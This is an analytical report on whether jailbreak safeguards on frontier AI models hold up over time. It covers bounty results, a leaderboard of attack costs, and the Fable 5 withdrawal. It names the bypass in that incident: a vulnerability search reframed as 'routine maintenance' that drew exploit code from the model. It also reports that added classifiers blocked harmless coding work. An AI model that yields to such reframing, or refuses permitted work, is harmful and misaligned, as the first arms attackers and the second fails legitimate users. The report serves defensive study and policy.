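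- In July, the GPT-5.6 system card disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the card, some took only hours, though the testers had extensive inside access.

The 2026 figure of six hours can't be compared with the 2025 figure of seven, because the first is for cyberattacks and the second is for biology. Companies have invested more in safeguards for biology, and they can block a biology topic without upsetting many customers. UK AISI has not published a newer figure for biology.

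### Has any safeguard withstood its testers?

Some safeguards have withstood a particular group of testers for a particular period. The 2025 prototype withstood its bounty, as did the final system in the 2026 paper. Neither result is much of a guarantee, because participants in the public demonstration broke a related design, and outside experts broke the system just before the final one.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI reported another case in which safeguards on some models appeared to hold. It attacked four models with one automated toolkit and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every subject tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300.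 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

Measuring attacks in dollars rather than hours has the advantage of including the computer's share of the work. But UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol's model family in every round of testing before launch, though OpenAI may have repaired those particular faults by the time FAR.AI ran its test. FAR.AI's toolkit also recombined known techniques, while UK AISI's experts could study the defence and devise new attacks against it. FAR.AI itself says that a good result does not certify that a model is secure, and that for some models an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

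In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that had looked strong on fixed tests. Any claim that a safeguard is strong should therefore state who attacked it, what they knew about it and when they stopped.

### Better design or repeated repair?

UK AISI attributes the improvement in safeguards both to better design, through additional layers of defence, and to ongoing repair, through more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

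Anthropic's switch to the exchange classifier comes closest to isolating the effect of a safeguard's design. Cunningham and colleagues had the ordinary input classifier read the answer too, without any special training, so the gain should not come from extra examples of attacks. High-risk breaks per attempt fell by about half. But one of the two systems had only two such breaks, and a difference at least this favourable would arise by chance about one time in four if the systems were equally robust. The two systems also guarded different Claude models.

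Later results are harder to compare because too many things changed at once. Before testing the third system, Anthropic trained new classifiers from newer models, replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers freer access. The easier access and higher reward should have made breaks more likely, so the scores may understate how strong the later systems are.

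OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were written to beat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. However, half of those prompts came from an automated attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better against adaptive attackers quite unlike the ones it had trained on. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond known attacks. These tests covered the model without its surrounding classifiers, so they don't show how long the whole system would last.

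A safeguard can also look stronger simply because it blocks more. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and admits that this gets in the way of legitimate users. A fair comparison has to hold the false positive rate constant.

The record suggests that both causes contributed, but it doesn't show how much each did. They are also hard to separate in principle, because testers' reports often lead to a new design. Anthropic, for example, adopted the exchange classifier to deal with attacks that people had found in the old system.

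A developer could separate them by building four versions of a guard and giving each to new testers, with the same questions, pay, access and false positive rate. The hours to a universal jailbreak might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Trained on last year's attacks | Trained on all attacks found since |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| New design | 15 hours | 30 hours |

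Here repair doubles the time and the new design triples it. The testers would have to be new, because people who had broken the old design could use that experience. Each version would also need many testers, because one lucky person could change any of the four numbers.

This would still measure only what past repairs had added. To measure what continuing repair adds, a developer would have to keep one copy of the safeguards fixed, keep updating another, and let equally skilled groups attack both. Anthropic's public demonstration kept one set of classifiers unchanged for a week. A second set, updated every evening, would have allowed the comparison.

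## What happened when a safeguard failed in public use?

Testers in a bounty programme report an attack to the developer, who can fix it before it is widely known. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the White House as well as Anthropic, and about a day later Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The two sides still dispute how serious the jailbreak was.

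### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, and only a small group of customers could use it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Everyone else got Fable 5, so only safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

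Outside testers and Anthropic staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the Washington think tank CNAS, citing the model's documentation, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true only if that jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal.

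Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a simple bypass. When they described a search for software flaws as routine maintenance, the model did work that it had refused when they called it a security review. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statement give the sequence that followed, in Washington time.

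- **Thursday 11 June, evening:** Amazon called administration officials about its report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.
- **Friday 12 June, 1 p.m.:** According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.
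- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the directive. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that officials gave no details at first and that the company never refused to fix anything.

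### The repair

The government let Mythos 5 return for a limited group on 26 June. The group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair. The company trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but gives no test results.

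The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained that the June version was too strict. Anthropic had given that version an unusually large *safety margin*, meaning its classifiers deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for danger, and real attacks usually score above 0.6. If the developer blocks everything above 0.6, an attacker can get through by disguising a request so that it scores 0.5. Blocking everything above 0.3 stops that attack, but it also stops every honest request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Someone may still lower a request's score from 0.35 to 0.25 by disguising it, but they gain little because the request was nearly harmless to begin with. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass was of this last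 kind.

In a more detailed account of its classifiers, Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign work that they are not meant to block. It rates finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, though the safety margin blocks a large share of such requests. By Anthropic's scheme, the new classifier therefore targets work that is permitted or very close to it.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She seems to have been half right. Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so made the model refuse honest programmers more often.

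It is also unclear how much the repair limits the help an attacker can get. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit code. Someone whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 may therefore get much the same help. The repair makes more sense as a precaution, in case the technique could have produced more dangerous output from Fable 5.

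### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them. The claim would be true if one attempt in 200 succeeded, or if 150 in 20,000 did. Anthropic also says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

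The figure is also a rate per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and Anthropic monitors the service for misuse.

The 99% figure is not evidence about other techniques. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, even a retrained guard protected less well against modified attacks than against the original attacks.

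FAR.AI's test, published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, is more informative about other techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. None was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If the 1,500 attacks were a random sample of such combinations, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 500 combinations would be a universal jailbreak for the model.

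But FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so it would not have counted a bypass as narrow as the one Anthropic describes. The result also doesn't show that the new classifier helped, because Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak in the June version either.

### Can a government require an unbreakable guardrail?

The officials had a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic had presented Mythos as dangerous enough to need regulation, and it relied on guardrails to keep the public version safe. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that he couldn't understand how anyone could call a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" not serious. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the model's full cyber abilities, which, if true, left little point in having a restricted version.

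Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, about 100 security professionals also said that other models could do the same kind of work, and that the controls took the best tools away from defenders. Even Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model doesn't give adversaries "significant new security capabilities".

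This is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. According to Kahn, Amazon's researchers had given the model some code with known vulnerabilities. A weak model's success on that code doesn't show that Fable 5 would have found only easy flaws in other code. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

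Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed this bypass, and he did not publicly ask for a perfect guardrail. But if one narrow bypass is enough to force a model off the market, the developer effectively needs a perfect guardrail, because somebody will find another bypass. Anthropic argues that this standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, since perfect resistance is probably "not currently possible" for anyone. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle, but points out that developers can make attacks much harder in practice.

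Cybersecurity supports this view without a general theorem like Vassilev's. A defender and an attacker can send the same request about the same code, and no classifier that sees only the text can tell them apart. A guardrail that stopped every attacker would therefore have to turn away many defenders too. Anthropic acknowledges that the text isn't enough to separate them in riskier work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking into them, where it matters who is asking and whether they have permission. It expects to block such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

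An imperfect guardrail can still be useful because it stops people who lack the skill or patience to get around it. But it only does this if the bypass is hard to find or use, and Amazon's was easy. The officials were therefore right to care about a simple technique, even if they were wrong about how much it unlocked.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack abilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software vulnerabilities.

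The framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The scores add up to a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain limits how far the other three can move that rating.

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model find one type of flaw in online payment pages. In January, few public tools can find these flaws, and only a small group knows the technique. By September, ordinary models find them without a jailbreak, and someone has posted the technique online. The scores might be as follows.

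| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | January | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Abilities like those of a model without safeguards | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 2 | 2 |
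| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 1 | 3 |

The total is 6 out of 12 in both months. In January, that puts the jailbreak in the middle of the scale. In September, the zero for capability gain overrides the other scores, because an attacker can get the same result without the jailbreak. The developer should still deal with it, but through its ordinary policies and security practices.

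The baseline therefore moves as models improve. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A moving baseline helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it can hide a general rise in danger. If several companies release poorly guarded models that can find serious flaws, a jailbreak of any one model will score lower, even though attackers now have more ways to do harm. The framework's founding sponsors also make many of the models it would grade.

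The framework would not have settled the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's evidence points to a capability gain score of 0, while the claim that the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities points to a score of 3. But both sides could have used the framework to decide what to test. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run such tests by reproducing each reported attack and trying it on other companies' models. CNAS would also grade whether a jailbreak works for one reply or throughout a long agent task, which the Forum doesn't score separately.

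The framework is still a consultation draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime. It also plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

### The time and cost of a repair

Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the directive, which no publisher of open weights could have done. Restoring access took much longer, as the controls lasted 18 days. By comparison, Sangfor needs about 16 hours to train its guard against a new threat. Anthropic doesn't say how long its own training took, and the 18 days also included reviewing the evidence, testing the repair and negotiating with the government. When a government has to approve a repair, the technical work may take only a small part of the time.

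The interruption affected all of Fable 5's customers, most of whom probably had no interest in finding software flaws. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch. After the interruption, it promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. It also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

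Some of the burdens on customers are permanent. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy hurts its business. In September, AWS (2026) explained that Fable's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, also carries extra terms on data retention, safety review and access. Anthropic and AWS have built a system that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control.

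The government did not get permanent protection in return for these costs. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In practice, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised to keep looking for others, share what it found and let officials test the repairs.

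That work has no obvious end. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. Gray Swan's tests showed that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Anthropic models tested included Claude Fable 5.2, the second update to Fable 5 in about six months.

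## When does a safeguard have to be tested again?

A safeguard that held in one version of a model may fail in the next, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and two updates to it in about six months. A safeguard may also fail in a model that nobody has changed. Providers can retest at fixed intervals or in response to events, and each approach misses failures that the other would catch.

### Why a passed test expires

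A test result applies to one model with one set of tools, attacked by certain people using certain methods, and scored by one grader. A change in any of these can make the result obsolete.

Adding tools, lengthening the context window or training the model further can make an old test misleading. In tests by Talokar and colleagues, an agent scored more than twice as high for completing harmful tasks under an attack designed for agents as under one designed for chatbots. A provider that added tools to its chatbot and repeated the old test would have missed most of the danger.

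Better *elicitation* (drawing out what a model can do) can overturn a test result even if the model stays the same. The first released version of TAR seemed to contain almost no knowledge of dangerous biology until Qi and colleagues tested it in its normal chat format. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its own 2024 evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step). Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to seriously underestimate its models.

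Attackers also learn while a system stays the same. The classifiers in Anthropic's public demonstration were unchanged throughout, yet they held for five days and failed in the last two, so they would have passed a five-day test. The prize money may also have contributed to the failures.

A test can become unreliable if its attacks leak into the guard's training data. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard improved far more against the strategies it had trained on than against modified versions of them. A test that contains only strategies from the training data would therefore overstate the guard's improvement against real attackers who modify those strategies.

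Changing the grader can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the best reports answered fewer questions when the grader required full detail instead of half. If a developer switched to the stricter standard between two tests, the safeguard would seem stronger even though it hadn't changed.

### Retesting by the calendar or after an event

Retesting on a schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first, but a safeguard can fail between tests. If it is equally likely to fail on any day and the provider tests it every six months, a failure that nobody reports will last three months on average before the next test.

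Shorter intervals reduce the gap but can make the tests less thorough. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its changelog that the three-month schedule had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations instead of thorough ones. The 2024 revision therefore extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining, or a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts gains in efficiency as well as extra computing.

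An event can make a new test necessary long before the next scheduled one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two such events from one summer. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, early tests of Astra, another unreleased model, suggested that it might have reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber ability. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned outside evaluations before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

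Retesting after events fails when nobody notices the event, such as when an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. Small losses can also add up without any one being large enough to trigger a retest, as could happen under Sangfor's five-point limit. The company that wants to release the model also usually decides what counts as a jump in ability.

It makes sense to retest safeguards both before system changes and on a regular schedule. A provider knows when it is about to change the model, its tools or its context window, so it can test before customers get the change. The schedule is needed because the provider can't predict when attackers will improve.

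### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Each developer writes a *Framework*, which describes how it manages severe risks in general, and a *Model Report*, which explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable.

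Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires *Risk Reports* that cover all the company's public models together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and calls for stronger safeguards at each.

| Rule | Intervals | Events |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Update the Model Report "at least every six months" for the developer's most capable models; assess the Framework at least "every 12 months" | Update the report when the case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined"; finish the update before releasing a deliberate change that triggers one |
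| Anthropic's policy | Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Publish an analysis when releasing a "significantly more capable" model, or "within 30 days" of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
| OpenAI's framework | "Periodic deeper dives" to check quicker evaluations | Measure dangerous abilities "during each covered deployment" |

Illinois's SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028. These audits can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but a yearly audit would have happened at most once in the six months when Anthropic released three versions of Fable.

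The Code's list of events matches the causes of expiry fairly well. It includes new tools, further training, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A developer also has to assess its Framework if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". But the developer doesn't have to make the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed. This exception doesn't take into account that people can get much better at breaking a model's safeguards during a year in which the model stays the same. An update then depends on the developer noticing that the safeguards have become less effective.

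Developers don't always need to run a new test for a new report, because they may reuse any earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. Testing therefore takes up about four weeks in every 26 if a developer tests twice a year, and four in every 13 if it tests quarterly. This makes Anthropic's complaint about its old schedule easier to understand.

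Anthropic's policy does not list incidents or new jailbreaks among the events that require an extra published analysis. A repeat of the Fable 5 episode would therefore not require one by itself, although Anthropic would presumably investigate it and could cover it in the next Risk Report.

The policy does commit Anthropic to continue keeping its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. To check this, Anthropic would have to attack both the old and the new classifiers with current methods. If testers broke both within an hour, Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the safeguard would be poor. Anthropic also expects to meet a stricter standard, under which jailbreaks are hard to use reliably and for long, but it won't guarantee this against attackers who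 keep adapting.

Outsiders have limited ways to check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the company's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI (2026) has also published a governance document that explains how its practices fit the EU Code and California's AI law. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process with three stages: research, use by employees and public release. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review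 before it moves to the next. No stage follows public release, so any later retesting has to come from monitoring or from work on a new version.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company policies it studied all use ability thresholds and prescribe safeguards as a model approaches one. This works well when ability rises between versions. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports, for example, that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical after rating GPT-5.6 Cyber as High. Ability thresholds work less well when the model stays the same and its safeguard gets weaker.

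### Keeping a safety case live

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this model won't give novices serious help with chemical weapons", and breaks that claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. OpenAI says it has begun to use them.

A safety case written only once goes out of date, as any test result does, so safety researchers have proposed updating it continually. The developer would list the assumptions behind each claim, choose an indicator for each assumption, and decide in advance which indicator values would require reviewing the argument. The EU Code comes close to requiring this. The developer has to list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which the report's justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

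Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a developer claims most expert testers would need more than 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons requests. Ten experts have each tried for 30 hours and failed. If half of all experts could succeed in that time, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.5¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The claim is well supported on the day of the test, but it depends on several assumptions.

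| Assumption | Indicator | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know no better methods than the testers did | New experts attack the system every three months, and staff watch public forums | An expert succeeds within 30 hours, or a published method works |
| The classifier sees everything the model reads and writes | A record of the model's tools and context length | Any addition, before customers get it |
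| The automated grader is accurate | Chemists re-mark 100 random answers every three months | They disagree with more than five marks |
| Updates don't undo earlier protection | 300 new variations on past attacks every week | Two or more succeed |

For the last threshold, suppose 0.1% of these variations normally succeed, and the developer wants to know if the rate rises to 1%. If a single success in a week's 300 tests reopened the claim, the developer would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching the rise in any given week. But a normal week would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of a false alarm, or about one false alarm a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Requiring two successes cuts false alarms to about 4% of weeks and still gives the developer an 80% chance of catching the rise in the first week.

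Suppose that, after five months, one of the new experts finds a universal jailbreak in 12 hours. One success doesn't prove that most experts could do the same, but it crosses the agreed threshold, so the developer has to re-examine the claim. If other people can easily copy the jailbreak, publishing it will make the claim false. The developer then has to check whether the broader claim still holds without this one, perhaps because account monitoring would catch the attacker in time. If it doesn't, the developer should restrict access until the classifier is repaired.

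To restore the claim, the developer needs to show that new experts who have studied the jailbreak still fail for 30 hours against the repaired classifier, not just that the classifier now blocks that jailbreak. The original ten experts failed without knowing the new method, so their results are little evidence about attackers who know it.

A live safety case depends on its thresholds, and a developer under commercial pressure could loosen them after a bad reading. The EU Code offers some protection, because the EU's AI Office receives each report with a log of what the developer changed and why.

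### Models that nobody can recall

If a hosted model fails a retest, its provider can repair or withdraw it, but neither step would change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Retesting an open-weight model can still be useful. The publisher can learn what to leave out of the next model, and companies that run the current one can learn that they should strengthen their own classifiers. Governments can learn that a danger has grown, for instance because someone has posted a dataset that restores filtered knowledge.

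The EU Code partly addresses this before release. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the developer distributes the model. It suggests, for example, withholding the weights from public download at first. This lets the developer find weaknesses in a hosted version while it can still fix them. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case people bypass or disable the safeguards. For open weights, that margin has to cover every later improvement in attacks, so the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and consider whether the result would be acceptable.

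The rules fit less well once a model's weights have been released for download. The Code tells developers to withdraw or recall a model when its risks become unacceptable, but they can't recall downloaded weights. A developer could also argue that it owes no six-monthly update because its own version hasn't changed, even if other people have fine-tuned their copies. Under the Code, monitoring after release lasts until the developer stops making the model available. If a developer takes a dangerous model off its website, its duty to monitor the model therefore appears to end, even though other people can keep using their copies.

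## What do older engineering fields show about durable and maintained protection?

Long before AI, engineers had to protect things that nobody could take back or look after indefinitely. A spy can keep a copied message for decades, and buried nuclear waste stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. Software makers, by contrast, have repaired some programs for so long that researchers can check whether the repairs help.

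### Cryptography: lasting designs and temporary keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like. Cryptographers still work this way. They publish a design, use it for decades and keep changing the keys.

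A good encryption method lasts because breaking it requires solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to produce a huge number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but the largest number of this kind factored by 2020 had 250 digits, and RSA users commonly choose numbers with 617 digits.

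Lengthening a key also adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender. A cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible keys, so an attacker who tries them one by one needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. At a trillion attempts a second, finding a 56-bit key takes about ten hours, and finding a 128-bit key takes about five billion billion years. DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. The government had a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits by 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005.

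Users replace cryptographic keys much more often than the designs that use them. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57, 2020 edition) gives each type of key a *cryptoperiod*, which is how long people may use it. It suggests one to three years for a private key that signs documents and no more than two years for encrypting data with a shared secret key. Some temporary keys last for a single exchange. A short cryptoperiod limits how much a thief can read with a stolen key and how much material an attacker can collect for analysis.

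A new cryptographic key is a fresh random number, so what an attacker learned about the old key doesn't help against the new one. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a retrained guard classifier usually resembles the one it replaces, and attackers can use much of what they learned from the old version against the new one.

Sometimes engineers have to replace an entire algorithm. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, and practical increases in RSA's key length would not protect it for long against such a machine. NIST published three standards designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. Under a draft plan from the same year, US federal agencies would stop using RSA and related methods to protect data after 2035.

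Such a change is practical only if the original engineers allowed for it. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. Engineers can therefore add a new algorithm and keep supporting the old one until everybody has switched. If they had built a single algorithm and key length into the format of every message, all browsers and servers would have to change on the same day. A device with the algorithm fixed in its chip may need a new chip.

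A system that can switch encryption algorithms risks being switched to a weak one. In 2015 researchers described Logjam, an attack that interfered with the negotiation over which encryption to use and pushed connections back to weak encryption from the 1990s, which many servers still accepted. A replacement is therefore complete only when servers stop accepting the old algorithm. Even then, it doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can store until a quantum computer can read them.

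The lesson is to decide before release which parts of a safeguard should last and which should be easy to replace. Anthropic's classifiers reflect this to some extent, because the company can retrain them without changing the model they guard.

### Software: does repair make old code safer?

Software companies spend a great deal on finding and repairing security flaws. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether this pays. Publishing a repair also tells criminals about the flaw, and many owners take months to install it. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, C_priv the extra cost of attacks while only criminals know about the flaw, and *p* the chance that criminals would have found it by themselves. Publishing lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

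p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 20, *p* has to exceed 83%. It would be that high only if a program had so few flaws that criminals were likely to find the same ones as honest researchers.

Rescorla tested whether the supply of flaws was running out by using a public database to count those found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He found no reliable decline in any of them. Even an analysis that favoured repair gave flaws a half-life of about three years (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5). He concluded that companies should put less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks and installing repairs quickly. He made an exception for research into new classes of flaw and into automatic ways of finding them.

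Two years later, Ozment and Schechter asked in *Milk or Wine* whether software security improves or worsens with age. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, so if repairing flaws didn't help there, it probably wouldn't help elsewhere. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then traced each through old versions of the source code to find when it first appeared. Rescorla's database didn't reliably record this information.

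The first version studied already contained 87 of the 140 flaws. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first, so the study covered much of the same code over seven and a half years. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of that period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

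So the code did improve, but slowly. The median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had been more optimistic, but it now carries a correction: the supply of vulnerabilities starts to shrink later, and shrinks more slowly, than Ozment had predicted.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, which is the study's main weakness. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the study period, reports would have fallen even if the flaws were no harder to find. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the evidence to 2020 and examined 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. Both programs had fewer known flaws per line of code as time passed,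 but developers did not reliably write safer new code than before.

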